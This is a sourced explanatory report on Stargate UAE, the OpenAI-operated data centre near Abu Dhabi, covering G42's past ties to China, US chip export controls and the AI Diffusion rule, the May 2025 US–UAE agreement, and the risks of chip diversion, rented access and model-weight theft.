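# Hosting frontier AI compute abroad: Stargate UAE and other overseas campuses

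## Stargate UAE and the parties that share control of it

Stargate UAE is an artificial-intelligence data centre under construction near Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is building it. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, will use it and operate it with Oracle, an American cloud-computing company. The partners plan a capacity of one gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. It is the first site outside the United States in Stargate, the programme of very large data centres that OpenAI announced in January 2025. OpenAI announced similar projects in Norway and the United Kingdom later that year.

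American technology companies have run data centres abroad for decades, but Stargate UAE differs in what it will house and who owns the buildings. Exporters need the US government's permission to ship the chips to the UAE, and the models that run on them may be among the most capable in the world. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the builder, G42, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). Washington was already concerned about G42's earlier ties to China.

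Stargate UAE is the first phase of the UAE–US AI Campus, a master plan for up to five gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Press accounts often confuse the two. Varghese, in *Stargate UAE*, wrote that the new data centre would be much larger than the 1.2 gigawatts planned for Stargate's first American campus in Abilene, Texas. That is true of the whole campus, but Stargate UAE itself, at one gigawatt, would be slightly smaller than Abilene. Other American companies may join the campus. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and three chip companies, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). The National reported that a year later everything beyond the first phase was still on paper.

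### What a frontier cluster does

A cluster is a large group of AI chips linked by a fast internal network so that they can work as one machine. A frontier cluster is big enough to train or run frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The industry usually measures a cluster by the electrical power it can draw, because chips change from year to year. The National estimates that one gigawatt of computing capacity running at full load would use almost three times as much electricity as all the UAE's data centres do today. In 2025 those centres used about 3 of the country's 173 terawatt-hours.

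Clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, thousands of chips spend weeks or months on a single calculation, constantly exchanging partial results, to produce a file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who copies that file can run the model. Inference is the more routine job of running the finished model to answer users. A much smaller group of chips loads the weights and handles each request, with little need to communicate with other groups. Training therefore favours chips that sit close together, while a company can spread inference over many sites near its customers.

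Both jobs put a full copy of the model's weights on the site's machines. A training site also holds the unfinished versions of the model and the software that improves it.

The public statements emphasise inference in Abu Dhabi. In their joint announcement of 22 May 2025, the partners promised "low latency inferencing", or answers with little delay (SoftBank Group, *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*, 2025). A week earlier, officials had described a campus from which American companies could serve everyone within 3,200 kilometres, nearly half of the world's population (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, expected the campus to meet demand for training as well. The same Nvidia chips do both jobs, so the hardware would allow training there. The obstacle would be OpenAI's own policy. In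 the security statement for its overseas programme, OpenAI lists keeping "the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America" among its guiding principles.

According to *OpenAI Stargate UAE* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, no part of the site was running in mid-November 2026. Epoch AI expected two buildings to start up in December with 200 megawatts, the equivalent of about 253,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, at a cost of $7.6 billion. It projected the full gigawatt for January 2028, at $37.9 billion. The evidence for these dates is thin. Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old, and it inferred the December opening partly from progress at a similar data centre in Ajman, another of the emirates. A more recent account comes from an interested party, G42's data-centre company Khazna. Its chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, said in August that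 crews had enclosed both 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement and that Khazna would hand over capacity to customers in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In May, the UAE's ambassador to Washington announced that a first batch of chips had arrived in the country, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), but he did not tie them to this site.

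### OpenAI for Countries

The Abu Dhabi project is part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme that OpenAI launched on 7 May 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI offers to help a government build data-centre capacity at home, provide a version of ChatGPT in the local language, keep improving the security of its models, and set up a start-up fund with local and OpenAI money. The partner country invests in Stargate in the United States. OpenAI set a goal of ten such projects for the first phase. The Decoder reported that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, traced the idea to the AI Action Summit in Paris, where several governments had asked for their own Stargate.

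OpenAI presents the programme as a democratic alternative to authoritarian AI. It also has a financial motive, since global expansion is one key to making its enormous investments pay off, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025).

The UAE signed first. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a two-way bargain, with a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati money for Stargate sites in America. OpenAI also promised to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", while Varghese reported a larger commitment, a paid-tier subscription for every resident. Norway followed with the programme's first data-centre project in Europe, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*.

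OpenAI's ties to Abu Dhabi have grown since the UAE project began. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, was already a partner in the American Stargate by then. In November 2026 OpenAI signed further agreements with the Abu Dhabi government, its investment institutions and its energy companies, and regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. Abu Dhabi builds for OpenAI, buys from it, and may soon own a larger share of it. This may make it harder for OpenAI to insist on unwelcome security demands or to leave.

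### Who builds, who operates and who can reach what

Under the joint announcement, G42 will build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Nvidia will supply its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems. Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, will contribute networking and security, and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, is listed as a partner with no stated task. Cisco (2025) said its chief executive signed a memorandum of understanding with the other five companies. Such memorandums normally record intentions and leave the binding terms to later contracts, which in this case are not public.

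Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, promised in the Commerce Department's release that American companies would operate the data centres. Jasmin, speaking of Khazna's data centres in general, told Khaleej Times that they are "run by our team" and not by anyone else. That team has more than 230 specialists, and its monitoring platform covers energy, cooling, equipment performance and security. The two statements can both be true if they refer to different parts of the work. In an ordinary colocation arrangement, the business that SemiAnalysis assigns to Khazna, the landlord maintains the power, cooling and physical security while the tenant runs the computers. Stargate UAE probably divides the work the same way, but no public document confirms it.

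It is also unclear who pays for what. The Decoder wrote that G42 funds the project, but the G42 statement reported by IEEE ComSoc covered only the construction of the buildings. The chips are a separate and very large purchase. Epoch AI lists G42 as their "likely" owner and OpenAI as their user. Ownership matters for control because a US export licence goes to a named recipient, who must then comply with its conditions.

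The table gives, for each layer of the site, the parties with known access and the points that remain unknown.

| Layer | Who can reach it | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Building | G42, which builds it through Khazna | Who decides which people may enter the halls that hold the chips |
| Power | State-backed Emirati energy companies outside the fence; probably Khazna inside it | Whether OpenAI or Oracle has any protection against a deliberate cut |
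| Racks of chips | OpenAI and Oracle as operators; G42 as likely owner (Epoch AI) | Who owns the chips by contract, and whose technicians repair them |
| Network | Cisco, as supplier of equipment and monitoring software for OpenAI's workloads | Who administers the network once it runs |
| Software | OpenAI and Oracle | How they divide the work, and whether any G42 employee has an administrator's account |
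| Weights | OpenAI, and nobody else without its direct approval, by its own rule | Which models OpenAI will place there |

The last row relies on OpenAI's own security statement, which says that no person or organisation will gain access to its information systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval. That commitment does not settle who can physically reach a server, and someone with physical access can attack a machine in ways a remote intruder cannot. G42's response to that concern is its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and compliance controls for areas that hold US-controlled chips. Fierce Network's *Cisco and G42 deepen tech partnership for AI in the UAE* reports that Cisco acts as its technology integrator. An American supplier is therefore involved in the controls, but the framework belongs to G42, the landlord.

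### Why the chips need permission

The US government's control over the site comes mainly from export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods and technologies that companies may not send to certain places without an export licence from it. The licence names the recipient and often sets conditions, such as where the goods may be kept and who may use them. The rules also cover later shipments from one foreign country to another and transfers between users within the same country.

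The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) brought advanced AI chips under these rules in October 2022 to address "U.S. national security and foreign policy concerns". China was the main target. A chip that trains a chatbot can also help to design weapons or sift surveillance data, and the seller cannot tell from the chip how the buyer intends to use it. BIS later extended the licence requirement to exports of such chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country, even if the company itself is elsewhere, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi faces the same requirement as its parent.

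In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). BIS uses these groups to decide how strictly to treat exports to each country. They mainly affect which licence exceptions are available, which let exporters ship without a separate application. Fewer exceptions are available for countries in the D groups. Group A:5 receives the most favourable treatment, according to the National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026). However, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs reads the rule as still requiring a licence for AI chips, except for three categories of recipient.

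Licensing works best for physical goods such as chips, but customers can rent computing power over a network without receiving a chip, so someone must also check the customers. In May 2025 the U.S. and UAE governments agreed to strengthen these checks and reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

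### Three separate harms

The first harm is that chips or computing power reach China. This can happen through diversion, when someone moves the hardware to a forbidden user after a lawful export, or through remote access, when a Chinese customer or its front company rents the machines without moving them. David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, played down the danger in May 2025, saying that AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" (The National, 2025). His point is reasonable for diversion, since racks are heavy and an inspector can count them, but it doesn't apply to remote access because the hardware stays in the building.

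Counting racks does not detect the theft of model weights, because the thief copies a file and leaves the chips in place. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few storage drives, which can be carried in a briefcase. A government that finds rented access can shut it off, but the owner of stolen weights cannot take the copy back. OpenAI acknowledges in its security statement that some advanced models may carry risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments".

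The third harm is loss of the site, through attack or a break with the host government. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target, according to The National. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that six people told Reuters the UAE was revising its plans for the campus as a result. If a cluster were destroyed, OpenAI would lose capacity and the cluster's owner would lose billions of dollars, but China would gain nothing.

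The revised plan would replace the single campus with a network of smaller sites, some of the facilities underground. The National points out that each extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling, and that splitting a cluster can slow training. Each would also need its own guards, staff checks and secure network. The new layout would be harder to destroy from the air, but it would give thieves more possible ways in.

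## G42's ties to China and US controls up to January 2025

American officials were uneasy about G42 well before it agreed to host computing for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. The company was founded in 2018, and Sheikh Tahnoon is its chairman. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, studied in the United States and later gave up his American citizenship for an Emirati one, according to Asia Times. At the start of 2024, its key investors were Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, according to a letter to the Commerce Department from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024).

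Sheikh Tahnoon controls G42 and is also the UAE's national security adviser, which complicates diplomacy. During a visit by the sheikh, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, raised concerns with him about G42's work with Chinese companies, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder summarised.

### Equipment, investments, partners and staff

G42's best-documented link to China is its equipment. Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US sanctions for its alleged ties to China's military, provided G42's technology infrastructure, according to the New York Times report as described by Fortune (2023). A week after the report, G42 confirmed that it used Chinese hardware suppliers by announcing that it would stop. In February 2024, G42 said it had also sold its shares in Chinese companies.

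G42's partners included BGI, a Chinese genomics group. BIS put BGI subsidiaries on its Entity List in March 2023 because it feared that their genetic data could help the Chinese government with surveillance. Foreign parties on the list need a licence to receive controlled American goods, and BIS often refuses one.

The evidence on staff and research is more mixed. Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee, set it out in the letter of 3 January 2024. Xiao had held leadership posts at Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati spyware maker DarkMatter, which Gallagher called a corporate affiliate of G42. Pegasus had opened a Beijing subsidiary with Xiao as its executive director. The State Department had already fined former American employees of DarkMatter for breaking arms-export law. Gallagher also listed 13 G42 subsidiaries and affiliates for possible inclusion on the Entity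 List, ten of which have a Chinese city in their names.

Other items in the letter show only that people knew each other. One is about a scientist who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 and founded an AI laboratory in Beijing with China's science ministry. He had worked on joint projects with a G42 subsidiary and lectured at the same conferences as one of Xiao's university colleagues. In its web summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused him of stealing military-funded American research. In the letter itself, Gallagher made the weaker charge that the man had done such research while he belonged to a Chinese programme that requires its members to acquire technology for Beijing.

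Gallagher argued that American products held by G42 were "at significant risk for diversion" to its Chinese affiliates, but he did not cite a case in which G42 had passed controlled technology to China. According to the web summary, OpenAI was among the companies whose dealings with G42 exposed them to Chinese theft. OpenAI had partnered with G42 only a few months earlier, in October 2023.

### The intelligence claims

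Several of the most serious claims come from anonymous officials describing intelligence that is not public. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the CIA had produced a classified report on Xiao. Officials feared that G42 could pass American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government, and warned that it could have given China the genetic data of millions of Americans.

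A more specific allegation came out in October 2025, five months after the Stargate UAE announcement. According to Middle East Eye, the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached China and helped it extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Two of the newspaper's six sources said the technology went to Huawei. US officials believed it included software that optimises a missile's flight and might also have civilian uses, according to the news article *India's close Muslim friend provided China with military technology used by Pakistan*. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, described the transfer as components for targeting and flight systems, and wrote that Huawei had passed them on to the Chinese military.

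G42 rejected the report as "false and defamatory allegations" from sources with questionable motives, according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech that Pakistan used* (2025). American officials disagreed about whether G42 knew the technology would help the Chinese military.

These accounts all derive from one newspaper article, so they do not corroborate each other, and they differ on whether the technology was software or parts. Six sources make it likely that such intelligence existed, but they do not show that it was correct or that G42 intended the result. If the claim is true, the transfer took place before G42 promised to break with its Chinese suppliers.

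### What G42 says it gave up

In December 2023 Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would replace Chinese hardware with American equipment. "We cannot work with both sides," he said, according to Fortune (2023).

A month later, G42 replied to Gallagher. According to Space War, it denied any connection to the Chinese government or its "military industrial complex", but acknowledged that its worldwide partnerships included "some Chinese companies" and said this was standard practice among global technology companies.

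In February 2024 G42 announced the sale of its Chinese holdings. Gallagher released a statement on 11 February, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) reports that he was glad to see G42 "reduce its investment exposure" and said no company in China is truly private. His wording was more cautious than G42's claim to have sold its holdings.

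Evidence of the sale comes largely from G42 itself. A White House official later spoke of Huawei's removal as a fact, which gives that claim some support. Neither step affects knowledge that Chinese partners may already have gained, or the personal and research contacts that Gallagher described.

### Chip licences for the Gulf

G42 had a strong commercial reason to side with the United States. In October 2023 BIS extended its year-old chip controls to Country Groups D:1 and D:4 as well as D:5 (Federal Register, 2024). The UAE was in D:4 at the time, so exporters then needed a licence to send advanced AI chips there.

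Gallagher's letter had no legal force. He asked Commerce to examine whether G42 and the 13 affiliates belonged on the Entity List, and to explain by 2 February any decision to leave any of them off. A listing would have damaged G42's relations with its American suppliers, and possibly Washington's relations with the UAE. The Biden administration instead tried to tie G42 more closely to an American company, and BIS later licensed chips for it.

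### Microsoft's investment

On 16 April 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced that Microsoft would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement between the two companies, which they drew up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. They committed to obey US and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity, and to improve the security and compliance of their joint infrastructure, according to Microsoft (2024).

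Two months later, White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra called the deal a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei, according to Fortune (2024). He said Washington wanted "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries with a strong American military or economic presence.

The arrangement gave an American company, Microsoft, a seat on G42's board and a contract it could enforce. It also made Microsoft responsible for supervising G42 while it had $1.5 billion invested in the company, so reporting a breach would hurt its own investment. Microsoft has publicly described the subjects the agreement covers, but not how to determine whether G42 has broken it. An export licence is easier to police because BIS can refuse the next shipment.

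### Validated data centres

On 2 October 2024, BIS extended its "validated end user" scheme to data centres. The scheme already let trusted buyers in China and India receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The new version covered data centres in any country where AI chips needed a licence, except the D:5 countries, so sites in the UAE could apply but sites in China could not.

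An applicant had to show BIS how it would run the site. BIS asked for:

- a list of current and potential customers
- its dealings with parties on US sanctions and export blacklists
- the physical security of each location and the rules on which employees could reach the machines
- its cybersecurity plan and network design, with an account of how much computing each use would need
- a plan for keeping forbidden technology and suppliers out

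A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments then decided. One factor was whether the host government had given Washington assurances about safe and secure use, so a company could not win approval without that government's help.

Approval came as a letter with conditions that depended on the risk. These could include barring access for people working for entities or countries of concern and limiting the computing power available to such customers. Twice a year the data centre had to report its stock of chips, how it was using them and who its customers were. The information on use and customers addressed remote access. American officials could inspect its records on site, and BIS could suspend or revoke its status.

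BIS expected only ten applications under the rule, so it had a few large sites in mind. Three months later it rewrote the scheme as part of a much broader rule.

### The AI Diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. BIS justified the rule on the grounds that advanced models could help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance, but could also bring large benefits in the hands of vetted users under secure conditions. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to meet the main security requirements.

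The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips worldwide, then eased it depending on where a company was located and headquartered. The table summarises the three levels set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

| Countries | Advanced AI chips | Weights of closed frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 listed partners, including Norway and the United Kingdom | No individual licence for companies with headquarters there, after a one-time certification | Local companies may hold them, and may also keep them at secure sites in most other countries |
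| Most other countries, including the UAE | Licence needed; BIS would normally approve up to a national quota and refuse beyond it | BIS would normally refuse local companies |
| Macau and the D:5 countries, including China | BIS would normally refuse | BIS would normally refuse |

OpenAI's two later European hosts were thus in the easiest group, and the UAE was not.

BIS measured the quotas in total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million points from 2025 to 2027, equal to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 points each. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances could get up to double. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the first two buildings of Stargate UAE at about 253,000 H100 equivalents, five times the UAE's basic quota.

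Large projects would have needed validated status. A company from the middle group could apply to become a "national" validated user, with an allowance that rose each quarter, reaching about 270,000 H100 equivalents in one country by the end of 2026 and about 320,000 in 2027. The first phase in Abu Dhabi would just have fitted within this allowance, but the full gigawatt, with five times the power, would have exceeded it.

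Companies from the listed countries could become "universal" validated users and build in most of the world. They could place no more than 7 percent of their total AI computing power in any one country outside the listed group, and no more than 25 percent in all such countries combined. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

The route depended on who owned the chips, which is still unclear for Stargate UAE. The owner had to apply, and any separate operating company needed its own validated status. If G42 owned the chips and OpenAI and Oracle ran them, all three might have needed approval.

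**Security.** Validated data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, with some additions. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. Server halls could have no windows. Sites needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators needed procedures against the seizure of chips, and hardware and software to detect tampering. National applicants also had to show how they would prove that the chips were still in the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals take to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers, since a chip that has been moved far away takes longer to respond.

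Several conditions match the complaints about G42. An applicant had to end its dependence on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and networking equipment. It had to tell BIS about every joint venture with a Chinese company and almost any Chinese shareholding, and BIS would examine whether Chinese interests could influence its managers or owners. The applicant, its parents and its subsidiaries had to have no ties to military or military-intelligence users. Nobody tested how that last condition would apply to a company whose chairman is a national security adviser.

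**Training and inference.** A validated user needed BIS's permission to train a controlled frontier model outside the listed countries. Without that permission, it could still fine-tune such a model there using at most a quarter of the computation of the original training, run finished models for customers, and rent out chips for inference. A frontier site in Abu Dhabi could therefore have served users without BIS's permission but would have needed it to train a new frontier model.

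### The control on model weights

Before the rule, export controls covered chips but not the models trained on them. BIS created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand H100s would need almost four months to perform that many operations at peak speed, and longer in practice.

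BIS based its threshold on the amount of computation used in training because it considered this a reasonable proxy for performance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A developer can calculate the figure before training ends, when the model's abilities are not yet clear. But better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less computation, and that model could fall below the threshold.

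Open-weight models were exempt, and the threshold for controlling closed models could rise. A closed model was also exempt if its training took less computation than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. As open models improved, more closed ones would have become exempt. This was sensible, because controlling a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download an equally good model. It also meant that a single strong open release, from China for example, could exempt many American models at once.

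The licence requirement also covered weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, as the law firm King & Spalding points out, and altered copies of weights, such as fine-tuned or compressed ones. A company that rented out computing power for a foreign customer's frontier training had to ask whether the customer meant to export the resulting model.

US controls treated moving model weights to a country differently from giving them to a company there, which was important for a site like Stargate UAE. OpenAI could have kept its weights in Abu Dhabi without a licence if the building met the security standard, because an exception covered companies from the listed countries almost everywhere except Macau and the D:5 group. For a validated user, a company from a listed country also had to own or operate the building. An American operator would probably have met this condition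 even if G42 owned the building. To give G42 a copy of the weights, OpenAI would have needed a licence, and BIS would have started from a presumption of refusal.

The rules on staff access were similar. Permanent employees of any nationality could work with the weights without a separate licence if their company was from a listed country. This exemption would not have covered a G42 technician. Serving users over the network did not raise this problem, because they receive the model's output, not its weights.

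### Withdrawal

The AI diffusion rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, before the main compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its enforcement staff not to apply it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The partners announced Stargate UAE on 22 May, a week after the compliance date.

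BIS said it would formalise the withdrawal of the rule with a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The journal's entry for the rule, Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), was still online in July 2026 and linked to a planned rescission on the government's 2025 agenda. The entry is not enough to determine whether BIS ever published the notice.

The separate October 2023 licence requirement for chips remained in place. It is unclear whether BIS has since adopted any other rule on where companies may keep the weights of closed models. Unless it has, OpenAI's decision to place a model in Abu Dhabi depends on its own security policy and any conditions BIS attaches to the chips.

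## The May 2025 US–UAE agreement and the dispute over Chinese access

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE signed an AI agreement. Most of President Biden's AI diffusion rule would have taken effect that day. The rule would have held the UAE to a quota and a long list of technical conditions. The new agreement relied instead on Emirati promises, the presence of American companies at the site, and checks that the two governments had yet to work out. Critics doubted that this would prevent Chinese access to the computing power.

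### The published terms

The UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with "strong protections to prevent the diversion of U.S.-origin technology", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). It also promised to control who could use that technology, the U.S. Department of Commerce said. The two governments tightened customer checks and limited the campus to American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers.

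These are press statements, and they leave open who will inspect the data centres, how a provider gets approval and what happens if the UAE breaks its commitments. In *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (SemiAnalysis, 2025), Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi expected a joint working group to settle the customer checks before the chips went into service.

The UAE's most concrete promise was to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to the White House. Read literally, a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would require Emirati support for five gigawatts in the United States. But buying a minority stake in a site counts as investing in it, and lending part of the cost counts as financing it, so the UAE could meet the promise with much less than the full price. G42's American sites were small by comparison. Its cloud company,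 Core42, ran 10 megawatts in Texas and a 70-megawatt campus in New York State that could pass 200 megawatts in 2026, according to Patel and colleagues.

Washington later tied chip exports to this promise. TechInformed reported that BIS approved the first exports under the agreement, worth several billion dollars, after the UAE had committed to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States. The matching investment addresses the complaint that the agreement moves AI capacity out of America, but it does not keep Chinese users from accessing the capacity in Abu Dhabi.

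### The reported chip quota

Two unnamed people told Reuters that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 until at least 2027, and perhaps until 2030 (Freifeld, *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*). G42 would receive a fifth, or 100,000 chips a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the rest. The 500,000 figure drew the most attention, but it was in neither the White House statement nor the Commerce Department's, as KSL noted in *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

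Bloomberg's sources gave the same annual total and said G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). The two accounts are consistent if the deal runs to 2030, because G42 would then receive 600,000 chips, each equivalent to roughly two of the older H100s.

On that estimate, G42's share would be about 200,000 H100 equivalents a year, four times the basic quota that the Biden rule had set for the entire UAE over three years. The American companies' share is harder to compare because the Biden rule gave them a separate allowance.

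Patel and colleagues called the 500,000 chips a "guaranteed" quota, but Bloomberg's sources said the two sides were still negotiating and the terms could change. Exporters also still needed a licence to ship the chips. The figure is better understood as a ceiling that negotiators had discussed.

### Why Washington agreed

Two days before the signing, Sacks said in Riyadh that the Biden controls were "never intended to capture friends, allies, strategic partners", according to KSL. The administration argued that blanket restrictions would push those countries towards Chinese suppliers. Patel and colleagues agreed that the deal would tie the Gulf to American hardware before China could compete there, but they also wrote that Huawei could not yet make enough of its Ascend AI chips to sell them abroad. That weakens the argument for haste, because if the UAE had no other supplier of chips in such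 numbers, Washington could have asked for stricter and more specific terms.

The agreement didn't require the UAE to side with the United States over China on everything. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the UAE could deepen its technology partnership with the United States and still keep its trade with China, its largest trading partner. In his view, it had to follow American standards only in computing, cloud services and chip supply. The Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were both present in the UAE when it signed the agreement, according to KSL.

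### Diversion of chips

Diversion starts with a lawful export. A buyer with a valid licence might resell the servers, or a freight company might change the paperwork and send them on through another country. A source told Reuters in February 2025 that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, KSL reported. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. The range is wide because outsiders can observe little of the trade.

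Sacks thought the problem was easy to manage. He told reporters that an official could visit the data centre and "count the server racks to make sure the chips are still there" (Bloomberg, quoted by Patel and colleagues). For a site like Stargate UAE, he is largely right. Each of Nvidia's GB300 racks holds 72 chips, weighs more than a tonne and depends on fixed liquid cooling. G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year would fill about 1,400 racks, which a small team could count in a day. A large theft would also show up as a drop in the site's electricity use.

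An operator who knows the date of the count could replace missing machines with borrowed or broken ones, so inspectors would also have to read serial numbers and test some of the chips. American officials would need Emirati permission to enter, which could give the operator notice.

Patel and colleagues called the fear of diversion "overplayed and unlikely", but for a different reason. They expected American hyperscalers, or companies closely linked to them, to operate most of the chips, and they counted G42 among the latter. Their conclusion therefore depends on trusting G42, whose Chinese suppliers and investments were a main reason for American suspicion. They still recommended unannounced inspections.

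The risk of diversion is probably lowest at Stargate UAE, where OpenAI and Oracle would quickly notice missing racks. It is higher for chips that G42 uses elsewhere, and higher still for small orders from little-known resellers. Boxed servers are much easier to smuggle than racks already connected to cooling pipes. Counting racks, as Sacks proposed, would not detect servers that never reach a known data centre.

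Telemetry, data that a machine sends automatically, could fill the gaps between visits. Software on each server would report its location and configuration to Nvidia, which would pass the information to the US government. Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had suggested this, but warned that anyone with physical access to a server could easily make it report a false location.

Measuring signal delay, as BIS suggested in the AI diffusion rule, is harder to cheat. A trusted server near the data centre sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. From southern China, roughly 6,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, the reply would take at least 40 milliseconds. The remaining ways to cheat are to extract the key, which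 takes skill, and put it in another device in Abu Dhabi, or to keep the chip offline. If the chip were offline, the authorities would know it had gone silent but not where it was.

According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that "neoclouds" outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Patel and colleagues class Core42 as one, so the requirement probably covers chips that G42 rents out, but it may not cover Stargate UAE.

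### Rented access and shell companies

A Chinese laboratory could use a chip in Abu Dhabi even if the chip passed every rack count and location check. It would only need an account with a company that rents out computing power. It could rent in its own name, through a foreign subsidiary, through a shell company with no visible link to China, or from an intermediary that had rented the chips legitimately.

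When the two governments signed their agreement, American law mostly did not cover renting out computing power remotely. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS's guidance had treated supplying computing power as a service outside the export rules, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. Restricting the campus to hyperscalers and approved providers therefore went further than the general rules. However, an American cloud company may have Chinese customers, and Howard Lutnick's promise that American companies would operate the data centres doesn't by itself keep those customers out.

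Patel and colleagues proposed strict identity checks for anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing power, and they gave an example of how such checks fail. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced most of the silicon for Huawei's Ascend chips on orders from Sophgo, which Patel and colleagues describe as a shell company. TSMC had physical goods and a specific design to examine, while a cloud provider has less information about what its customers are doing. It can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much network traffic, but many customers expect it not to look at their data or models.

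In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended export controls to rented computing. The rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It took effect on 19 November and applies worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also formally rescinded most of the AI diffusion rule, including the export category for model weights.

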